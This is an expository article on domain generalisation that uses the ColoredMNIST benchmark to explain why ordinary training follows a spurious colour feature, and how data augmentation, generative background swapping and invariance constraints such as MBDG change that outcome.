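# Invariance constraints and data augmentation when a misleading correlation reverses at test time

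## Why does ordinary training fail when the colour rule reverses?

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning that deals with making models work on data from new sources. A classifier trained to recognise tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals may fail at another hospital that stains its slides differently. Researchers call each source of data, with its own statistical distribution, a domain or an environment. In a domain generalisation experiment, they train a model on several domains and test it on another, without using any data from the test domain in training, not even unlabelled images. In unsupervised domain adaptation, by contrast, the model may use unlabelled data from the test domain, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

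One common cause of failure is a feature that predicts the label in every training domain and then stops doing so. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave the example of photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape alone, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. On that definition, a set of photographs from one place is not enough to identify which of its correlations are spurious.

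One remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as the same object in a different colour, and keeps the labels unchanged. An invariance constraint also requires the model to behave the same way across the altered copies, or across the training domains. Both methods can use the same altered images, so researchers can measure what the constraint adds. Much of the evidence comes from ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature and its correlation with the label reverses in the test domain. The benchmark is artificial, but simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what an ideal learner would do.

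### The goal and the ordinary method

Let f be a predictor and let R(f, e) be its risk in domain e, meaning its average loss on examples from that domain, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The aim of domain generalisation is to choose f so as to

minimise, over f, the maximum of R(f, e) over all domains e.

Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal in this form, as do Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*. The maximum is taken over every domain that could arise, but the training data cover only a few. The task is impossible without a further assumption, because an unseen domain could assign the labels in any way. Every method therefore assumes that something stays fixed across domains, and the methods differ in what they assume is fixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test such an assumption in advance.

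The ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the training domains and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss. Its justification assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but ERM is competitive even when that assumption is false. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets in their DomainBed testbed, and none beat its average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Its collapse on ColoredMNIST therefore needs a more specific explanation than general weakness.

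Ordinary training fails partly because of how the domains differ. Robey and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between domains, from concept shift, where the probability of a label given the input changes. In their model, the hospital slides show covariate shift, because a new stain changes how the cells look but not whether a given cluster of cells is cancerous. A single rule can then be right in every domain, and the difficulty is finding one that copes with unfamiliar-looking images. ColoredMNIST shows concept shift, the harder kind, in which the same image can call for different answers in different domains.

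### Building ColoredMNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem by giving each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with probability 0.25 to produce the recorded label, which is used for both training and scoring. About a quarter of the images therefore have a recorded label that contradicts the digit, and a model cannot tell which ones from the image alone.

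The experimenters added colour last. For each image, they flipped a copy of the recorded label with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain, then painted the digit red if the result was 1 and green if it was 0. Colour therefore agrees with the recorded label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, and the standard names of the domains are +90%, +80% and −90%. (Some tables list the flip rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 instead, in the same order.) Colour is as informative in the −90% domain as in the +90% domain, but with the opposite meaning.

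In the training domains, colour predicts the recorded label better than the digit does because colour is assigned from that label, not from the digit. If colour had been assigned from the digit with 90% agreement, it would match the recorded label only when colour and label both agreed with the digit or both disagreed with it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. That is below the 75% that shape achieves, and colour would add no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. In the actual recipe, colour carries information about which labels were flipped, which no other property of the image does.

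A red 3 illustrates the concept shift. Its shape suggests label 0 and its colour suggests label 1. In the +90% domain, the probability that its recorded label is 1 is (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75), or 75%. The same calculation gives 57% in the +80% domain and under 4% in the −90% domain. Because the pixels are identical in all three domains, a model with no information about the domain must predict the same label in each. Label 1 is the better prediction in both training domains, but it is wrong for more than 96% of such images in the test domain.

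### The 75% ceiling

A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy in every domain, because even a perfect reading of the digit matches the recorded label only 75% of the time. Papers usually measure success on the benchmark against this limit. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale versions of the images, so that it could not use colour, and it reached 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% on the test domain. A real network falls a point or two short of the limit because it misreads some digits.

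The 75% limit applies only to predictors that ignore colour. A rule that uses only colour scores 90% in the +90% domain, and the reversed rule scores 90% in the −90% domain. A result above 75% in one domain therefore shows that the model uses colour and that colour helps there, not that the experiment contains an error.

For the worst case over all three domains, though, no predictor can exceed 75%. The accuracy of any rule that maps images to labels is an average of its accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label and its accuracy on images whose colour disagrees, weighted by the share of each. Accuracy is therefore a linear function of the colour agreement, and the average of a rule's accuracies at 90% and 10% agreement equals its accuracy at 50% agreement. At 50%, colour carries no information about the label and no rule can beat the 75% that comes from reading the digit perfectly,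 so the lower of the two accuracies is at most 75%. By the worst-case standard of domain generalisation, a perfect reader of digits that ignores colour is optimal. Compared with that reader, a model loses at least one point in the −90% domain for every point it gains from colour in the +90% domain.

### Why the best rule on the training data follows colour

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the benchmark to two bits per image, one for what the shape indicates and one for the colour. With this version, one can calculate the predictor that ERM would find with unlimited data.

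With domains of equal size, pooling the +90% and +80% domains gives a colour agreement of 85%. The pool keeps no record of which domain an image came from, so the difference between 90% and 80%, the only visible sign that the colour rule is unstable, disappears in the average. Shape agrees with the recorded label in 75% of the images throughout. Once the label is fixed, the two clues are independent, because separate random draws decide the label flip and the colour flip. For independent clues the evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of images in which the clue agrees with the label:

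- colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- shape: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

When the two clues agree, the sum is 2.83 and the label matches them 94% of the time. When they conflict, the difference of 0.64 favours colour, which is right in 65% of those cases. The most accurate rule on the training pool therefore follows colour whether or not the clues conflict, so it makes the same decisions as a model with no access to shape. The following table gives the share of images in each situation.

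| Which clue matches the recorded label? | Pooled +90% and +80% domains | −90% domain |
|---|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy of following colour | 85% | 10% |
| Accuracy of following shape | 75% | 75% |

Colour's ten-point advantage in training becomes a 65-point deficit in the test domain. Kamath and colleagues obtain the same rule by minimising the squared error, with labels coded as +1 and −1. Their ERM predictor outputs 0.8889 when both clues point to the positive label, and −0.3077 when shape points to the positive label and colour to the negative. These outputs are the probabilities above on a different scale, where a 94.4% chance of the positive label corresponds to 0.889 and a 34.6% chance to −0.308. On the reversed domain the predictor is wrong 90% of the time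 and has an average loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that outputs zero for every image.

Networks trained on the actual images behave much as the calculation predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues report that their ERM model scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, a little higher than the predicted 85% and 10%. No rule that generalises can exceed 85% on the pool, so the extra training accuracy probably comes from memorised images. The test score suggests that the network sometimes followed shape when shape and colour disagreed, which an ideally calibrated model would never do with these probabilities.

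Label noise matters as much to this result as the colours do. With clean labels, shape would always be right, and its log-odds would outweigh those of any imperfect clue. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that ERM is most useful where some available predictor has zero error, since that predictor is also perfect across the domains. Shape can still determine the model's decisions when the labels are noisy. In a variant that Kamath and colleagues analyse, with 10% label noise and colour agreements of 80% and 75%, shape has log-odds of 2.20 against 1.24 for colour. The ERM predictor then makes the same decisions as one that uses shape alone, even in the reversed domain. Colour still affects its confidence, so the reversal can make its probabilities worse without changing its accuracy. Its average loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 under the reversal, whereas the shape-only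 predictor's loss stays at 0.18.

### Holding out a different domain

In the usual presentation of ColoredMNIST, the model trains on the +90% and +80% domains and is tested on −90%. DomainBed tests on each domain in turn and trains on the other two. This rotation is a useful check on the arithmetic because the predicted outcome changes completely with the test domain.

Holding out the +90% domain leaves a training pool with agreement rates of 80% and 10%. The average is 45%, so colour has log-odds of −0.20, which points in the reversed direction but is far too weak to outweigh shape. Holding out the +80% domain leaves rates of 90% and 10%, which average 50%, so colour carries no information. In both cases the best rule on the pool follows shape, and the predicted accuracy on the held-out domain is 75%, minus any loss from misread digits. The last column of the table gives the accuracies that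 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM when they chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. They used no altered copies on this dataset.

| Held-out domain | Colour agreement in the training domains | Pooled agreement | Log-odds of colour (shape: 1.10) | Predicted accuracy | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 80%, 10% | 45% | −0.20 | 75% | 72.7% |
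| +80% | 90%, 10% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 73.2% |
| −90% | 90%, 80% | 85% | 1.73 | 10% | 10.0% |

The two scores above 72% are within a point of what the greyscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues achieved, so ERM learned to recognise digits about as well as a model without colour information. It did this on images with the same colours and with no special term in the loss. The three scores average 52.0%, the figure in DomainBed's summary table. This average describes ERM poorly, because the method nearly reaches the ceiling in two cases and does far worse than guessing in the third.

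ERM therefore fails on ColoredMNIST when the training domains agree with one another about colour and disagree with the test domain. Colour determines the decision only if its pooled agreement is above 75% or below 25%; between those values, shape has the larger log-odds. Bringing the standard pool's agreement from 85% to below 75% would require replacing a little over 13% of its images with images from the −90% domain, which the engineer does not have in practice. The most accurate rule on the pool would then follow shape and score 75% in all three domains.

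Adding ten more training domains with agreements between 80% and 90% would not help, because the pooled agreement would stay in that range. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about methods that search for stable features in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. In the linear models they analyse, the number of domains matters less than how differently the domains disturb the spurious feature. If the domains all disturb it in the same way, the stable feature can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data.

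Guarding against the worst training domain instead of the average does not help either, although it looks closer to the stated goal. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution of this worst-case problem is also a stationary point (where the slope is zero) of some weighted average of the training risks. On ColoredMNIST, whatever weights the +90% and +80% domains receive, the weighted agreement between colour and label lies between 80% and 90%, so the log-odds of colour lie between 1.39 and 2.20. These values all exceed 1.10, the log-odds of digit shape, so every weighting leads to a rule that follows colour.

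### The pull of easy features

Everything so far concerns an ideal learner with unlimited data. Real networks are further inclined towards colour by simplicity bias, a tendency to favour features that are easy to extract, even when harder features are just as good or better. Colour is very easy to extract because a network can compute it from the relative brightness of two channels, whereas telling a 4 from a 9 depends on the arrangement of strokes.

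The standard demonstration is by Shah and colleagues in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, so relying on one feature is as accurate as relying on another. In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the trained networks relied on the simple feature alone. A ranking score stayed at a perfect 1.0 when all 249 complex features were scrambled, but fell to 0.5, the level of chance, when the simple one was. They also made composite images by joining a digit to a photograph, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. According to a summary in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the predictions depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembling didn't change that. However, when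 the 2026 work treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features, it finds that networks do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore contain information about the photograph even if its predictions don't depend on it.

Such experiments need datasets whose features are known exactly, so early work used constructions like coloured digits. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) formally defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) adds evidence from more natural images. It reports that when texture determines the class, networks learn from a few low-frequency cues (coarse patterns) even though the many high-frequency cues (fine detail) predict better. Once the coarse cues have reduced the loss, little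 gradient remains for learning fine detail.

The order of learning on coloured digits fits this account. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a two-class network during training and found that it learned colour rapidly at the start, while the digit became dominant only later. In their theory, colour comes first because a network first learns the features that explain more of the variation in the input. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, and smaller training batches weakened it. However, their framework assumes that the digit determines the label without error. With 25% label noise and 85% colour agreement, there is no reason to expect the late switch to the digit, because it would raise the training loss.

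Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that brings the ease of a feature and its predictive power together. They treat learning as compression. A model costs L bits to describe, and encoding the labels with its help costs on average D further bits per image, so the total for N images is L + N × D. A network should prefer the feature with the smaller total. Shape has the larger L. If it also has the smaller D, it overtakes colour once

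N > (L for shape − L for colour) / (D for colour − D for shape).

To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on a variant of ColoredMNIST with adjustable noise. When the digit was the better predictor, networks used colour on small training sets and the digit on larger ones. They also added watermarks that were highly predictive but hard to learn. In this case more data did harm, because networks relied on the digit at intermediate training-set sizes but abandoned it for the watermarks once they had enough images. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

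The formula has no switching point for the standard benchmark. In the pooled +90% and +80% domains, encoding a label takes about 0.61 bits given colour alone and about 0.81 bits given shape alone. Colour takes fewer bits to describe and fewer bits per image, so its advantage grows with every image added. A larger training set corrects simplicity bias only where the harder feature is the better predictor, and in these two domains the harder feature, shape, is the worse predictor.

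## What does data augmentation change, and when is it enough?

Ordinary training follows colour because colour agrees with the recorded label in 85% of the pooled training images. Data augmentation can lower that figure without any new data collection. If x is a training image with label y and x′ is its altered copy, such as the same digit in a randomly chosen colour, augmented ERM looks for the predictor f that minimises

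½ × average of ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ × average of ℓ(f(x′), y),

where ℓ is the loss on a single image. The first average runs over the originals and the second over the copies.

Each term in the augmented loss compares one prediction with one label, and no term compares f(x) with f(x′). This is ordinary ERM on a dataset twice the size. The model can therefore treat a red 3 and its green copy differently without an added penalty, as long as doing so lowers the average loss. Augmentation changes the training distribution but does not require the two predictions to match, so its effect depends on how well colour predicts the label after the copies are added.

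### How much recolouring is enough?

Suppose the engineer switches the colour of each copy, from red to green or green to red, with probability r. Colour then agrees with the label in a share 0.85 × (1 − r) + 0.15 × r of the copies, which equals 0.85 − 0.70r. It still agrees in 85% of the originals, so the agreement over the whole enlarged pool is

0.85 − 0.35r.

The switches do not depend on the digit's shape, so the 75% threshold still applies. The best rule on the pool follows shape once the colour agreement falls below 75%, which happens when r exceeds 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29. At that point the engineer has switched the colour of about 14% of the images in the pool. These images lower the colour agreement, as images from the −90% domain would have.

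A natural choice is to paint each copy red or green with equal probability, so that r = 0.5. Colour agreement falls to 67.5%, which gives colour log-odds of 0.73, compared with 1.10 for shape. The best decision therefore follows shape for every image, and accuracy on the −90% domain rises from 10% to the 75% ceiling.

The model's confidence still varies with colour. It gives the label that shape indicates a probability of 86% when colour agrees with shape and 59% when they conflict. In the −90% domain, its confidence should be higher when they conflict, because shape is right for 96% of those images and only 25% of the images where colour and shape agree. The model's average logarithmic loss there is 0.83, whereas a predictor that used shape alone would have a loss of 0.56 and one that always gave both labels a probability of 50% would have 0.69. Uniform recolouring is therefore enough if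 the measure is accuracy, but its probabilities are worse than uninformative ones when the colour rule reverses.

The table gives the same calculation for several training sets. The middle columns show the probability that the ideal model assigns to the label indicated by shape.

| Training set | Colour agreement | Log-odds of colour | Probability if colour agrees with shape | Probability if colour conflicts | Accuracy on −90% domain |
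|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85% | 1.73 | 94% | 35% | 10% |
| Originals and one copy each, r = 0.25 | 76.25% | 1.17 | 91% | 48% | 10% |
| Originals and one copy each, r = 0.5 | 67.5% | 0.73 | 86% | 59% | 75% |
| Originals and four copies each, r = 0.5 | 57% | 0.28 | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Originals and one copy each, r = 1 | 50% | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Copies only, r = 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

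Accuracy jumps at the threshold, while the probabilities change gradually. A real network would probably need more recolouring than the threshold amount, since colour is also the easier feature to learn.

Adding more uniformly recoloured copies weakens the dependence on colour but never removes it. With k copies of each original, the agreement exceeds 50% by 35/(k + 1) percentage points. To remove the dependence completely, as in the last two rows, the engineer can discard the originals and train only on uniformly recoloured copies, or keep the originals and switch the colour of every copy, so that each digit appears once in each colour with the same label. Either way, colour carries no information about the label, so ERM with unlimited data learns to ignore it, as it would with a constraint.

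This arithmetic holds only if the copies look like originals. Suppose the engineer makes grey copies instead. Among the coloured images, colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time. The best rule follows colour on the coloured images and shape on the grey ones, and it scores 10% on the −90% domain, where every image is coloured. A real network may do somewhat better, because it has to learn the shapes for the grey images, but the objective does not reward relying on shape when colour is available. Copies painted blue would have the same weakness.

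### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

Medical imaging researchers were already using random colour changes to cope with differences in staining between hospitals. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) explains in causal terms why such methods work. In its model, a hidden common cause links the domain to the label. For example, the country where a photographer works affects both the animals and the landscapes in the pictures. An intervention would break this link by setting the landscape without regard to the animal. Doing this physically would mean moving cows into deserts, but an engineer can sometimes simulate it by altering existing images.

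Let h_d stand for the features that depend on the domain, such as colour, and h_y for those that depend on the label, such as shape. Let g be the process that turns both into an image. An alteration simulates an intervention if

alter(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means that h_d takes a random value regardless of its usual causes. Altering the finished image must give the same result as changing the feature before the image existed. Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. Recolouring a ColoredMNIST digit satisfies it, since a repainted digit is identical to one that had the new colour from the start. Replacing the pasture behind a cow satisfies it only roughly, because the edit may cut off the hooves or leave green light on the animal's belly.

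The condition also explains why the last row of the table differs from the third. Uniformly recoloured copies behave like data in which colour and label are independent. Training on copies alone uses only such data, whereas augmented ERM mixes the copies with the original data.

Random crops and flips usually preserve the label too, but they leave the colour rule intact. A flipped red 3 is still red, so r = 0 and the colour agreement stays at 85%. For photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used standard random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter, and turned 10% of the images grey. On the digit datasets, they considered too much prior knowledge "off-limits" because the designer already knows which features will generalise. This is a fair objection to treating recolouring as a general solution. Recolouring works on ColoredMNIST because the engineer has identified the spurious feature in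 advance, which methods that learn from domain labels alone cannot rely on.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) later made the causal argument more precise in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They study training only on inputs altered in ways that leave the true outcome unchanged. In a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, they prove that such training estimates the causal effect at least as accurately as ERM. It is more accurate if and only if the alterations disturb the input along spurious directions, meaning directions correlated with the part of the outcome that the input does not cause. In this model, the equivalent of a crop or flip that leaves colour unchanged has no effect on accuracy.

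An optical experiment by Akbar and colleagues shows how much the choice of alteration can matter. Images of three by three pixels on a laptop screen affect the reading of a light sensor, while a hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the camera that records the images and the other on the sensor. On a scale where 0 corresponds to the true causal relation, the error was 0.83 with ERM, 0.71 with Gaussian noise added to the images, 0.62 with rotations and flips, and 0.51 with random rearrangement of the pixels. On ColoredMNIST, small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position also improved substantially on ERM.

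### Choosing an alteration from the training domains

An engineer may not know which feature is spurious. Ilse and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses from a list of ten common alterations, using only the training domains:

1. Split the images from the training domains into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each alteration on the list, train a classifier on altered images to predict which domain an image came from, and record its accuracy on the validation part.
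3. Average over five runs and select the alteration with the lowest domain accuracy, along with any others within its standard error.

The reasoning is that an alteration that hides the domain has probably randomised the features that depend on it. On ColoredMNIST, the algorithm selected hue and translation (shifting the digit within the frame). Ilse and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier with random changes of both kinds and compared it with ERM and two methods that look for invariance across the training domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which the same final layer is best in every training domain, while risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in risk between domains.

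| Method | Accuracy on the training domains | Accuracy on the −90% domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM with the selected alterations | 72.1% | 74.1% |

The last score is within a point of the ceiling. The settings of IRM and REx were tuned on the test domain, while the selection algorithm never used it. However, the algorithm started from a list that included hue, a hint the other two methods didn't have.

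The result is good evidence for recolouring but weak evidence for the selection algorithm, because the domain classifier had almost nothing to detect. Colour agrees with the digit's shape in 70% of the images in the +90% domain and 65% of those in the +80% domain. This difference is the only sign of the domain in an image without its recorded label, so even an ideal classifier could identify the domain only 52.5% of the time. The measured accuracies were 50.0004% for translation, 50.0006% for hue, 50.0024% for rotation and, at the highest, 50.4% for horizontal flips. The algorithm selected hue and translation by a few thousandths of a percentage point, although translation cannot change a digit's colour.

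The algorithm has a much clearer signal on rotated digits, where each domain has its own angle. Random rotation lowered domain accuracy to 64.7%, while every other alteration left it above 88%. Training with random rotations then raised average test accuracy from 85.7% to 95.9%.

Selection matters because alterations can destroy the features the label depends on. When Ilse and colleagues applied the whole list at once, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.4% on ColoredMNIST and from 95.9% to 70.5% on rotated digits. For example, a vertical flip can make a 2 look like a 5, which belongs to the other class. These results count against Akbar and colleagues' advice to use outcome-preserving alterations generously because they should do no worse than ERM. Their theorem covers alterations that preserve the outcome exactly, and many on a standard list do so only approximately.

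Imperfect augmentation can still help. In a synthetic regression task with five spurious and five genuine input features, Ilse and colleagues added strong noise to some of each. They found cases in which the resulting model generalised better than one trained with plain ERM, even though the noise damaged genuine features, provided that it covered at least three of the spurious ones.

### Randomising backgrounds with generative models

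Simple code can change the color of a digit, but it can't move a cow to a beach. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) therefore used a text-to-image generator, Stable Diffusion, to edit photographs to match descriptions such as "a photo taken at night". They trained classifiers on one style or setting and tested them on others. Averaged over four benchmarks, the edits gave a 5% improvement over the best conventional augmentation, which was only 1.1% better than ERM.

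Much of the work since then uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background. Unlike colour in ColoredMNIST, the bird predicts the label almost perfectly, so the problem is mainly that the background is easier for networks to learn.

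Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, did the equivalent of training on copies alone. They marked the bird by hand in 287 images and trained a small network to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest. A second network filled the hole each bird left. They then trained the classifier on birds placed on randomly chosen backgrounds, never on an original image. In the hardest test, they removed all the mismatched birds from the training set, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ERM and 92.2% with background swapping, 13.1 points above the next best method.

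In the same test, a heavy mixture of generic augmentations (colour jitter and two techniques that blend or splice pairs of images) lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little, and even scrambled pixels could give strong results, so breaking the link between bird and background apparently matters more than realism.

Results are more modest when the originals stay in the training set and the generated images do not target the rare combinations. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, doubled the Waterbirds training set with images from Stable Diffusion. With generic prompts ("a photo of" followed by the class), worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. It rose to 77.5% when they instead clustered the training images by appearance, tuned the generator to reproduce each cluster, and generated more images from the small clusters.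 Each figure comes from a single random seed, and ERM's score varied by about four points between runs, so neither change on Waterbirds is conclusive alone. However, the cluster-based images also improved results on two other datasets, by 5.2 and 6.1 points, while generic images changed them by less than 1.5 points.

One reason for the limited gain is that the original images still made up half of the training set. Even if the generated half had perfectly balanced backgrounds, the background would match the bird in 72.5% of all images. Luo and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer on a balanced set of generated images, and worst-group accuracy rose to 89.5%. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background.

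Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, diluted the correlation further. They used a generative model to repaint everything except the bird in each Waterbirds image, making two versions on water and two on land. With the originals included, the background matches the bird in about 59% of the images. Their ERM baseline, trained on the originals, had a worst-group accuracy of 70.8%. Training on the generated versions gave 89.6%, and adding a preliminary stage that taught the network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds raised this to 92.5%. However, the training that gave 89.6% also used Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, so it is not a result for ERM with augmentation. In the comparison they report, Group DRO reaches 91.6%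 without any generated images. The gain over ERM may therefore owe little to the new backgrounds.

A generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested this with chest X-rays. They sampled the training data so that a patient's sex predicted pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and trained generative models on the biased sample. They then added one synthetic image for each real one, with the correlation reversed. For example, if 95% of the real men were healthy, only 5% of the synthetic men were. In theory, this is the r = 1 row of the table, where the correlations in the real and synthetic data cancel and sex does not predict the disease.

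Synthetic images restored only part of the lost performance. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With no planted correlation, the classifier scored 91.4. At a bias of 95%, it scored 81.8 without synthetic images and between 82.2 and 84.3 with them, depending on how the researchers generated them. When the correlation was total, it scored 50.3 without synthetic images and 52.7 with edits based on an explicit causal model.

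The likely reason is that the contents of the synthetic images did not quite match their intended labels. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) describes a similar risk in text-guided editing. A prompt does not specify which features depend on which, so the generator relies on correlations in its own training data, and even a minor edit can introduce spurious changes. In the extreme X-ray test, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion, so the generator had no example of a healthy woman to help it separate differences caused by the disease from those caused by sex.

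## How is a model made to give the same answer for an image and its altered copy?

Consistency methods compare the model's predictions for an image and its altered copy, which augmented ERM never does. For a red 3 and its green copy, they measure the difference between the two predictions and train the model to reduce it, whatever the recorded label is. The main example here is Model-Based Domain Generalization (MBDG), an algorithm that Robey and colleagues derived from the worst-case goal of domain generalisation. The derivation shows which assumptions the method needs, and one of them is false for coloured digits.

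### The domain transformation model

Robey and colleagues treat every observed image as a version of an underlying image x. They write the version seen in domain e as G(x, e) and call G the domain transformation model. For the hospital slides, x stands for the cells themselves and G(x, e) for the picture hospital e would produce of them. G sometimes has a simple formula, such as rotating x by the angle e when the domains are rotation angles. Nobody can write down a formula for a change of stain, so G has to be learned from data.

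The theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that the images in domain e are distributed like G(X, e), where X is a random underlying image. The second is that the transformation leaves the label probabilities alone:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y^e = y | X^e = G(x, e)) for every domain e,

where X^e and Y^e are the image and label observed in domain e. Together, the assumptions restrict the theory to covariate shift, as in the hospital example.

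A predictor f is G-invariant if

f(x) = f(G(x, e))

for every domain e and almost every x, meaning that any exceptions have probability zero. Here f(x) is the full set of predicted probabilities, not just the most likely label. A model that gives one version of a slide a 90% chance of cancer and another version 60% is not G-invariant, although it would classify both as cancerous. G-invariance also differs from cross-domain invariance, which concerns a property of the model over whole domains. An engineer can check G-invariance on a single image, without its label, given a way to produce the copy.

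### Removing the maximum over domains

The original goal is hard to pursue because it contains a maximum over domains that the engineer has never seen. G-invariance removes this maximum in three steps:

1. The goal is to minimise, over f, the maximum over e of the average of ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e).
2. Under the two assumptions, that average equals the average of ℓ(f(G(X, e)), Y), so the domain now enters only through G.
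3. If f is G-invariant, f(G(X, e)) equals f(X). The average becomes that of ℓ(f(X), Y), which no longer depends on e, and the maximum can be dropped.

What remains is an ordinary risk with constraints:

minimise R(f) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y), subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every domain e.

The unseen domains now appear in the constraints instead of the objective. This makes the problem easier to approximate, because an engineer who can generate altered copies of images can test the constraints on them.

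The two problems are equivalent only if the search is limited to G-invariant predictors. Under the second assumption, this limit usually doesn't exclude the best predictor. Every version of an image has the same label probabilities as the underlying image, so a predictor that outputs those probabilities is G-invariant, and no other predictor has a lower average logarithmic loss. The exception is when versions of different images are identical. For example, if one domain shows digits upright and another upside down, an upright 9 and an inverted 6 can be the same picture, and no predictor can label both correctly.

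### From an equality to a limit

Exact equality is difficult to enforce on a neural network, so Robey and colleagues replace it with a limit on the average difference:

average of d(f(X), f(G(X, e))) ≤ γ for every domain e.

The number γ is called the margin. For d they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a two-class model gives a label probability p for the original and q for the copy, the divergence is

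p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence between p and q is zero only when they are equal. The default margin is 0.025, which is about the divergence between a prediction of 80% and one of 70%. The relaxed problem is the same as the original when the margin is zero. A positive margin γ reduces the lowest achievable risk by at most L × γ, where L bounds how quickly that risk falls as the margin widens.

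A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to build the constraints into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

R(f) + average over e of λ(e) × (divergence in domain e − γ).

The multipliers λ(e) cannot be negative. The method minimises this expression over f and maximises it over the multipliers. If the divergence in some domain is above γ, raising that domain's multiplier increases the expression without bound, so the expression stays small only if f meets the limit. If the divergence is below γ, the maximising multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect.

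The table shows how the ideal predictor changes with a single multiplier λ in the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, which has one bit for shape and one for colour. In this example, the model learns from the labels of the original images in the +90% and +80% domains, and each copy is red or green with equal probability.

| λ | Probability of the label indicated by shape, if colour agrees | The same, if colour conflicts | Average divergence | Accuracy on −90% domain |
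|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 94% | 35% | 0.479 | 10% |
| 0.22 | 90% | 50% | 0.209 | at the threshold |
| 1 | 83% | 65% | 0.044 | 75% |
| 1.46 | 81% | 68% | 0.025 | 75% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |

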